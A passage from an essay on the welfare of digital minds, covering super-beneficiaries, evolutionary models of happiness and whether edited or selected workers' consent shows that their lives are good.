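The article rejects the second step. It proposes that each experience lights up its own part of a landscape of possible experiences, and that more light in the same place adds less and less value. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, x units of welfare light a spot to a brightness of x/(x + 1), so one unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1. An excellent experience also lights the neighbouring spots, but a world that only repeats one kind of experience always has a value below 6, while a varied world can get close to 9.

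On this view, the designed world could be much less valuable than its total of 50,000,000 suggests, because the way to get the most welfare from limited resources would probably be to copy the most efficient mind. The theory also limits how much value barely good experiences can add, so no number of them can match a varied world of excellent ones. The article openly defends this limit partly on the ground that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so the limit can't be independent evidence that the conclusion is false. In its default form, the theory treats suffering the same way, so extra copies of the same misery matter less and less. That is hard to accept if the miserable world consists of a million copies of one unhappy worker.

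### Minds that get more from resources

The designed world matters only if such minds are possible. Shulman and Bostrom call them *super-beneficiaries*, beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They describe nine ways to produce them, some of which require no exotic feelings. For example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

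A rich mind could also avoid the diminishing returns assumed in the example by running faster. Over a wide range, a mind that runs 100 times faster uses roughly 100 times the resources and fits 100 years of experience into one. If the 10,000 minds in the spacious world each used their 100 units for speed, together they would live through as many subjective years as the million minds in the crowded world. A totalist would then have no reason to prefer the crowded world, and someone with a person-affecting view could welcome the gain because it would go to minds that already exist.

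The more speculative ways involve changing what minds feel or want. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure, because pleasure evolved to motivate behaviour rather than to be as great as possible. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the worst pains may be more intense than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Designers could remove the limits on pleasure and make it as intense as the worst pains.

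If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. This might show how few resources welfare could require, but it could equally show that satisfying desires isn't enough for a good life. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human-sized minds would be the most efficient at producing welfare. Vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, while a few giant minds would if it grows faster.

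Caviola and Saad list reasons digital minds might fall short of these hopes. Welfare may depend on clock time, in which case running a mind faster would not increase its welfare. Perhaps no individual can have a much greater capacity for welfare than humans do, which would rule out a welfare of 50.

Even if such minds are possible, competition gives nobody a direct reason to build them. Suppose the design with a welfare of 50 costs 2% more to run. The million units would still support about 980,000 of these minds, with 49 times the total welfare of the crowded world. But a worker that earns exactly the ordinary running cost can't pay the extra 2%. An owner could pay it out of rent, and so could a government that taxed the rent.

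### What selection does to feeling

If nobody spends resources on the minds' welfare, how they feel will depend on which feelings help them compete. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004) models how natural selection might have shaped human happiness. It compares selection to an employer, and happiness to the wage that motivates an animal to be productive. This wage can depend only on the animal's results, which are partly due to luck, and the body limits it to a range from 0 to 1.

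If the animal slackens slightly, every result below what full effort would be expected to produce becomes more likely, and every result above it becomes less likely. The strongest incentive therefore gives the animal maximum happiness above that benchmark and minimum happiness below it. The benchmark also moves as information arrives. In the version with both habits and neighbours, it is

benchmark = own output last period + average change in everyone's output

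Suppose a worker produced 100 units last month, and average output has since risen by 10. If she now produces 108, she has improved but still feels like a failure, because her benchmark is 110. If average output had fallen by 10, she would have been happy with 95. Rayo and Becker conclude in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the published version of the model, that happiness is volatile but keeps returning to its long-run average.

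If digital minds had feelings like these, falling to subsistence would not make them permanently less happy. If the fall hit everyone equally, it wouldn't make them unhappy even temporarily. But the model doesn't determine whether their average welfare would be positive, because its scale runs from the worst available feeling (0) to the best (1), and neutral could lie anywhere between them.

The model applies best to emulations, which would inherit human feelings. Rayo and Becker say that it concerns the environment of ancestral hunter-gatherers. The model assumes that happiness has a physical limit and that the employer can't see the worker's effort. A company that could inspect a digital worker's thoughts might instead reward good decisions directly. Rayo and Becker also note that some behaviour, such as a heartbeat, is automatic and needs no reward. A designer who knew the best action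 in advance could make more of a mind's work automatic.

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) comes closer to the case of designed minds. In its simulations, a designer wants a simple learning program to collect as much reward as possible and can choose whether the program experiences the reward itself, the reward minus what it expected, or the reward minus an aspiration level. Programs that experienced reward relative to expectations and aspirations learned faster and did much better in many environments, but they were "less happy". For example, a program with an aspiration level of 8 registers −3 in a familiar place that offers 5, so it looks elsewhere.

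So a designer who cares only about output may have a reason to build dissatisfied workers. But the researchers assumed that a program's happiness equals its internal reward, and subtracting 8 from every reward lowers that number whether or not anything feels worse. Dissatisfaction also made programs perform badly when their aspirations were too high or when many options were nearly alike.

Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, let traits like these compete over generations. They put 400 simulated foragers on a map. Each forager's momentary happiness depended on finding food and on comparison with a fixed group of others. Its longer-term happiness averaged past happiness and responded to its ups and downs. A weighted sum of the two determined motivation, and a forager that was more motivated than usual travelled further for food. At the end of each generation, the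 half that had gained the most food, after subtracting what their actions used up, left offspring with the same traits. Gao and Edelman ran each experiment ten times on each of four maps. The table shows the two extremes.

| Experiment | Trait that varied | Winners where food was scarce and scattered | Winners where food was abundant and in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether momentary or longer-term happiness motivates more | Longer-term | Momentary |
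| 2 | Pleasure from finding food | More pleasure | More pleasure, by a smaller margin |
| 3 | Weight on comparison with others | More comparison | Less comparison |
| 4 | Length of memory for past happiness | Longer | Shorter |
| 5 | Whether gains or losses affect longer-term happiness more | Gains | Gains |
| 6 | The same, with 70% of items poisonous | Losses | Losses |

The paper's abstract reports that comparing oneself with others does more harm when food is scarce, but the third experiment found the opposite. The effect of scarcity is also hard to isolate, because food was scattered on the map with the least of it and in patches on the map with the most. On the two maps with an average amount of food, foragers driven by momentary happiness won when the food was in patches, but neither kind of forager had a clear advantage when it was scattered.

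The last two experiments are the most relevant to a Malthusian economy. Minds that dwell on good news might win where most ventures do no harm, and minds that dwell on bad news might win where most ventures lose money. But the foragers felt nothing, as Gao and Edelman say, and they couldn't learn during their lives. The experiments show which control-system settings lead to more food, and a designer might be able to copy those settings without the feelings that accompany them in humans. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about designed minds, though they count against any general rule that competition favours happiness or misery.

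Digital minds may also lack the main evolutionary reason for intense pain, which is that an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments. A worker with a backup doesn't face that risk, because its line continues if one copy fails. This is some reason to hope that selection won't favor intense pain in digital minds, but an employer could still add pain if it improved the work.

### Does willingness show that a life is good?

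We could ask the minds themselves whether their lives are good, but their answers would be hard to interpret because employers and lenders would have chosen them for their willingness. Hanson expects copies to value their lives, and they might well say so.

In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one commenter says that if many people would let copies of themselves work for low wages, employers would hardly need to select for willingness. Another answers that it would be easy to find people who consent with almost no assurance about what happens to the copy, such as egoists who don't identify with their copies. Such an egoist's consent shows that she doesn't care about the copy, but it isn't evidence that the copy's life will be good.

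The copy's own willingness is better evidence, but how much better depends on how the employer obtained it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible workers, and 100 of them would have good lives in the job while 900 would have bad ones. All 100 accept the job, and so do 45 of the 900, who are unusually undemanding. Of the 145 who accept, 69% have good lives, so acceptance is fairly good evidence of a good life. Now suppose the employer edits the other 855, changing only their willingness to accept. All 1,000 then accept but only 10% have good lives, so acceptance no longer helps identify who has a good life.

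Copying adds a further problem. If the company picks one of the original 145 at random and makes a million copies, all million may say they are glad to exist. But this is one piece of testimony repeated a million times, and there is a 31% chance that it comes from a worker whose life is bad.

Editing could also make the work enjoyable, and the new willingness would then reflect a real improvement. Whether the mind needs to enjoy its work to be well off depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, willingness is good evidence of it only when pleasure causes the willingness. If welfare is getting what one wants, a mind that wants its job and has it is doing well in that respect, however it came to want the job. Some versions of that theory count only wants that are reasonable or that the mind endorses, but Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably meet such requirements.

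Defenders of selected consent can also point out that evolution selected humans for wanting to live. Creatures that wanted to live left more descendants whether or not their lives were good, so if selection makes a digital mind's testimony worthless, human testimony seems suspect too. This is a good reason not to ignore what digital minds say. But most humans can compare jobs, quit and complain, and evolution didn't edit each of them until they accepted a particular employer's offer. Giving some copies enough money to stop working and seeing how many continued would provide better evidence than asking them while they depended on the job.

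Even if the lives are good, it might be wrong to create minds designed to want them. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* argues that designing robots to want to serve human ends is permissible and not merely a new form of slavery. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's position is easier to defend if only the robot's contentment matters, but Bales's objection applies even if the robot is happy.

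Shulman and Bostrom compare the practice to genetically engineering children to have particular desires, which many people would oppose even if it were safe. They see two differences. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a programmer has to give a mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the added desire, and sacrifice herself out of guilt, while a digital mind could perhaps be free of such conflict. Each mind would have to be checked for this conflict, because one trained on human writing or copied from a human brain could agree to the job while part of it still wanted something else.
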